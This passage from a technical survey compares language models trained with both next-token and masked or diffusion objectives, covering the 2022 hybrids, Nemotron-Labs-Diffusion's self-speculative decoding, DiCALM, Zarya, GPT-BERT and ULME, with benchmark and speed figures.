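| Text used for next-token training | words missing in 90% of documents | intact |
| Next-token predictions per 100 tokens | about 86 | about 98 |
| Parameters | 125 million to 6.7 billion | 470 million |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 32 billion |

Model size can't explain the disagreement, because Artetxe and colleagues already saw the drop in performance at 125 and 355 million parameters, and the 470-million-parameter models lie between sizes at which the hybrids did worse. The longer training is also an unlikely cause, although no experiment rules it out.

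The mixing ratio probably explains part of the perplexity gap. The causal hybrid made about 14 percent fewer next-token predictions than the plain model. According to the power law that Wang, He and colleagues fitted for next-token training, 14 percent less computation would raise perplexity by 2 to 3 percent, about half the observed gap. This estimate is rough because the law comes from other models and text. With a masked share of 1/64, the same calculation gives an increase of about a quarter of a percent, far too little to show up in scores on nine tasks.

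Damage to the input could explain the rest. The 2022 hybrids learned next-token prediction mostly from damaged sentences such as "Heavy rain the valley", but the test uses intact ones. Samuel and Charpentier kept the two kinds of input apart, so their next-token training always used intact text.

The perplexity gap did not shrink with model size, as would be expected if the two objectives were competing for space in the network. Mixing did become less harmful to gap-filling as models grew. When the models chose among 32 candidate words for a gap, the hybrid with a bidirectional prefix trailed the purely masked model by 2.2 points at 125 million parameters and by 0.2 at 6.7 billion. Artetxe and colleagues likewise attribute the lasting harm in next-token prediction to damaged text and fewer predictions.

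### Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion

A larger system supports this explanation, because it combines a lot of masked training with intact text. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, describe a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that NVIDIA built from Ministral 3, a family of next-token models. They first trained on another trillion tokens of next-token prediction alone, then on 300 billion tokens with the loss

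$$L = L_{\text{next-token}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{diffusion}}$$

and kept this loss for instruction tuning. The diffusion half is block diffusion, so every training input contains the text twice, once with masks and once intact. The intact copy has a strictly causal mask, so the model can learn next-token prediction from every token of it in the same pass. Masked training therefore takes nothing away from next-token training except computing time.

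To find out what each objective does for the other, Fu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens with different parts of the recipe. The scores for diffusion mode are averages over six programming and mathematics tests:

| Training recipe | Diffusion mode |
|---|---|
| Block diffusion with two technical improvements | 57.1 |
| The same, after a trillion tokens of next-token training | 62.8 |
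| The same, with the next-token loss kept during diffusion training | 70.3 |

Keeping the next-token loss raised the diffusion score by 7.5 points. The earlier stage of next-token training added 5.7 points, but that comparison also includes the benefit of a trillion extra tokens.

Adding the diffusion loss had almost no effect on next-token performance. The average in next-token mode rose from 72.5 to 72.6 for the base model and from 63.2 to 63.6 after instruction tuning. A single test, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, contributed more than the whole gain after instruction tuning, because the model solved two more of the 30 problems. The instruction-tuned model's score for following detailed instructions fell by 3.0 points. The evidence that the diffusion loss improved next-token ability is therefore weak.

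Fu and colleagues also varied the weight of the diffusion loss from 0.1 to 1. Both modes did best at 0.3, scoring 69.8 in diffusion mode and 70.6 in next-token mode, and worst at 1, scoring 66.9 and 67.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that the objectives complement each other rather than compete. But they continued training a strong next-token model, so their experiments can't show whether the same balance would work from the start of pretraining.

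### What the second mode gains in speed

The practical reason for keeping both modes is that diffusion mode generates text faster. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model generated 2.6 tokens per pass in diffusion mode and averaged 63.2 on ten benchmarks, compared with an average of 63.6 in next-token mode.

Fu and colleagues got more speed by using the modes together, in a method they call self-speculation:

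1. The diffusion mode drafts a block of tokens in one pass. After "Heavy rain", it might draft "flooded the village streets".
2. The next-token mode reads the whole draft in a second pass and makes its own prediction at every position.
3. The system keeps the draft up to the first disagreement. If the next-token mode predicts "valley" where the draft has "village", the system keeps "flooded the" and adds "valley".
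4. The next draft starts from there.

The next-token mode makes the final choice of every token, so the text is essentially what that mode would have produced alone. After some extra training of the drafting mode, each round produced 6.8 tokens on average on a benchmark of varied requests, or 3.4 tokens per pass, since a round takes two passes. On an NVIDIA GB200 processor handling one request at a time, the system generated text up to 3.3 times as fast as in next-token mode. It was also 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3-8B with Eagle3, a method in which a small extra network drafts the tokens.

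The advantage depends on the processor having spare capacity, so Fu and colleagues recommend ordinary next-token mode when a server handles many requests at once. They also estimated that diffusion alone could produce 6.0 tokens per pass if the system could always identify which predictions were safe to keep. Current methods therefore use only part of the parallelism that the model has learned.

*DiCALM* (Le, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested a similar joint loss on smaller models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. These models, from the LFM2.5 family, replace most attention layers with short convolutions, which combine information from a few neighbouring tokens. The original convolutions could not use later tokens, so *DiCALM* added a branch that covers up to two tokens ahead. It compared each converted model with a next-token model fine-tuned from the same weights on the same two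 million examples.

The converted models wrote about 1.4 times as fast as the next-token baselines on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, the converted model scored 0.8 to 1.8 points lower on all four tests that require longer answers. At 350 million, two of these scores fell by 0.8 points, one rose by 1.7 and one hardly changed. The converted models did better on most multiple-choice tests, but some of the baselines did no better than guessing on them. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would score about 25, the larger next-token model scored 14.7, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. Accepting less confident predictions raised the converted model's speed-up on one instruction-following test from 1.5 to 2.2 times but lowered its score from 18.8 to 15.5.

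### Zarya's growing slots

*Zarya* (Sinev, Koziev and Leshchuk, 2026) uses a different schedule. It starts from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trains them on about 38 billion tokens of instructions and answers. Both losses apply from the beginning, each with a default weight of 0.5, but the masked task changes during training. The system divides each answer into "slots" of equal length, and this length grows from 2 tokens to 64 as training proceeds. Short slots keep the task close to next-token prediction, while long ones require the model to restore more tokens at once.

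Within each answer, the system masks some slots and moves them after the visible ones. With two-token slots, masking "Heavy rain" in "Heavy rain flooded the" gives "flooded the ___ ___". The model is trained to predict the next token within the visible slots and to restore the masked ones. Attention is causal throughout, but a masked position can still use text from both sides because, as in CM3, all the visible text now comes before it. Causal attention also lets the model store keys and values as it generates text, which fully bidirectional attention would prevent.

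There is little evidence yet of what Zarya gains from this. Sinev and colleagues report no ablations or speed measurements. The 2.33-fold speed-up they mention is for ReFusion, an earlier model whose decoding method they adopted. They give preliminary results only for the smallest model, which solved 26 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems, and no score for the Qwen3 model it started from. Zarya's training also rearranges the text used for next-token prediction, the kind of change that may have hurt the 2022 hybrids, so a comparison with next-token training on the same examples would be especially useful.

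### Few tests of encoding

None of these 2026 studies measured how well the models' vectors work for classification, extraction or search, and neither did Samuel and Charpentier in their study of 50 models. Their "masked mode" scores come from ranking answers by pseudo-log-likelihood, which is calculated from the models' output probabilities. A model can get better at filling gaps without its vectors becoming more useful to a classifier.

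Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned their 2022 hybrids on six GLUE tasks. The hybrid with a bidirectional prefix beat the next-token model at every size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. It trailed the purely masked model at four of the five sizes, by 0.7 to 1.3 points, but had the highest average among the smallest models. The hybrid thus served both uses fairly well. It recovered a good part of the masked model's advantage in fine-tuning, though its perplexity was 8 to 12 percent higher than the next-token model's.

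Charpentier and Samuel tested how well a model encodes text when the next-token part of its training uses intact text. Their model, GPT-BERT, was an entry in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. They trained versions with different shares of the two objectives and fine-tuned each on MNLI, once with a causal mask and once with a bidirectional one.

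For the model trained only on next-token prediction, the bidirectional mask improved MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points, which was within the noise. The improvement was 1.2 points when masked training made up 6.25 percent of the total, and it grew to more than 3 points with larger shares. A small amount of masked training was enough for the model to start using bidirectional attention, but the full benefit required more. The best MNLI score came from a model that spent about 15/16 of its training on masked prediction.

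That share is very different from the 1/64 that sufficed for masked mode on fresh text. Repetition is a likely reason. The larger GPT-BERT processed about 31 billion tokens from a corpus of 100 million words, so it must have trained on each text roughly 200 times. Samuel and Charpentier's later rule of 16 next-token passes would give next-token prediction about 8 percent of that training, close to the 1/16 they chose for GPT-BERT. But the rule is meant to produce good answer rankings, so the best share for encoding could differ when text is plentiful.

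GPT-BERT won both text tracks of the contest. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining the objectives clearly improves on single-objective baselines. The contest scores are weaker evidence for this than the comparison of different shares of the two objectives, because the organisers' baselines had much less training and GPT-BERT also changed the architecture. Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT averaged 81.5 on the contest's GLUE tasks, compared with 77.9 for LTG-BERT, the masked model on which it is based, though some of that gain may come from the new architecture and training text.

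A model can also be trained directly for both uses. *ULME* (2026) adds a few learnable tokens after a query and uses their vectors as embeddings for search. The answer's tokens come next and can attend to the learnable tokens, so the next-token loss on the answer also trains the embeddings. The model needs only one causal pass for both tasks, whereas GritLM, an earlier combined system, switches between two kinds of attention. The learnable tokens and shared pass don't require masked prediction, so if this method succeeds, it would show that an embedding loss can supply what next-token pretraining lacks.
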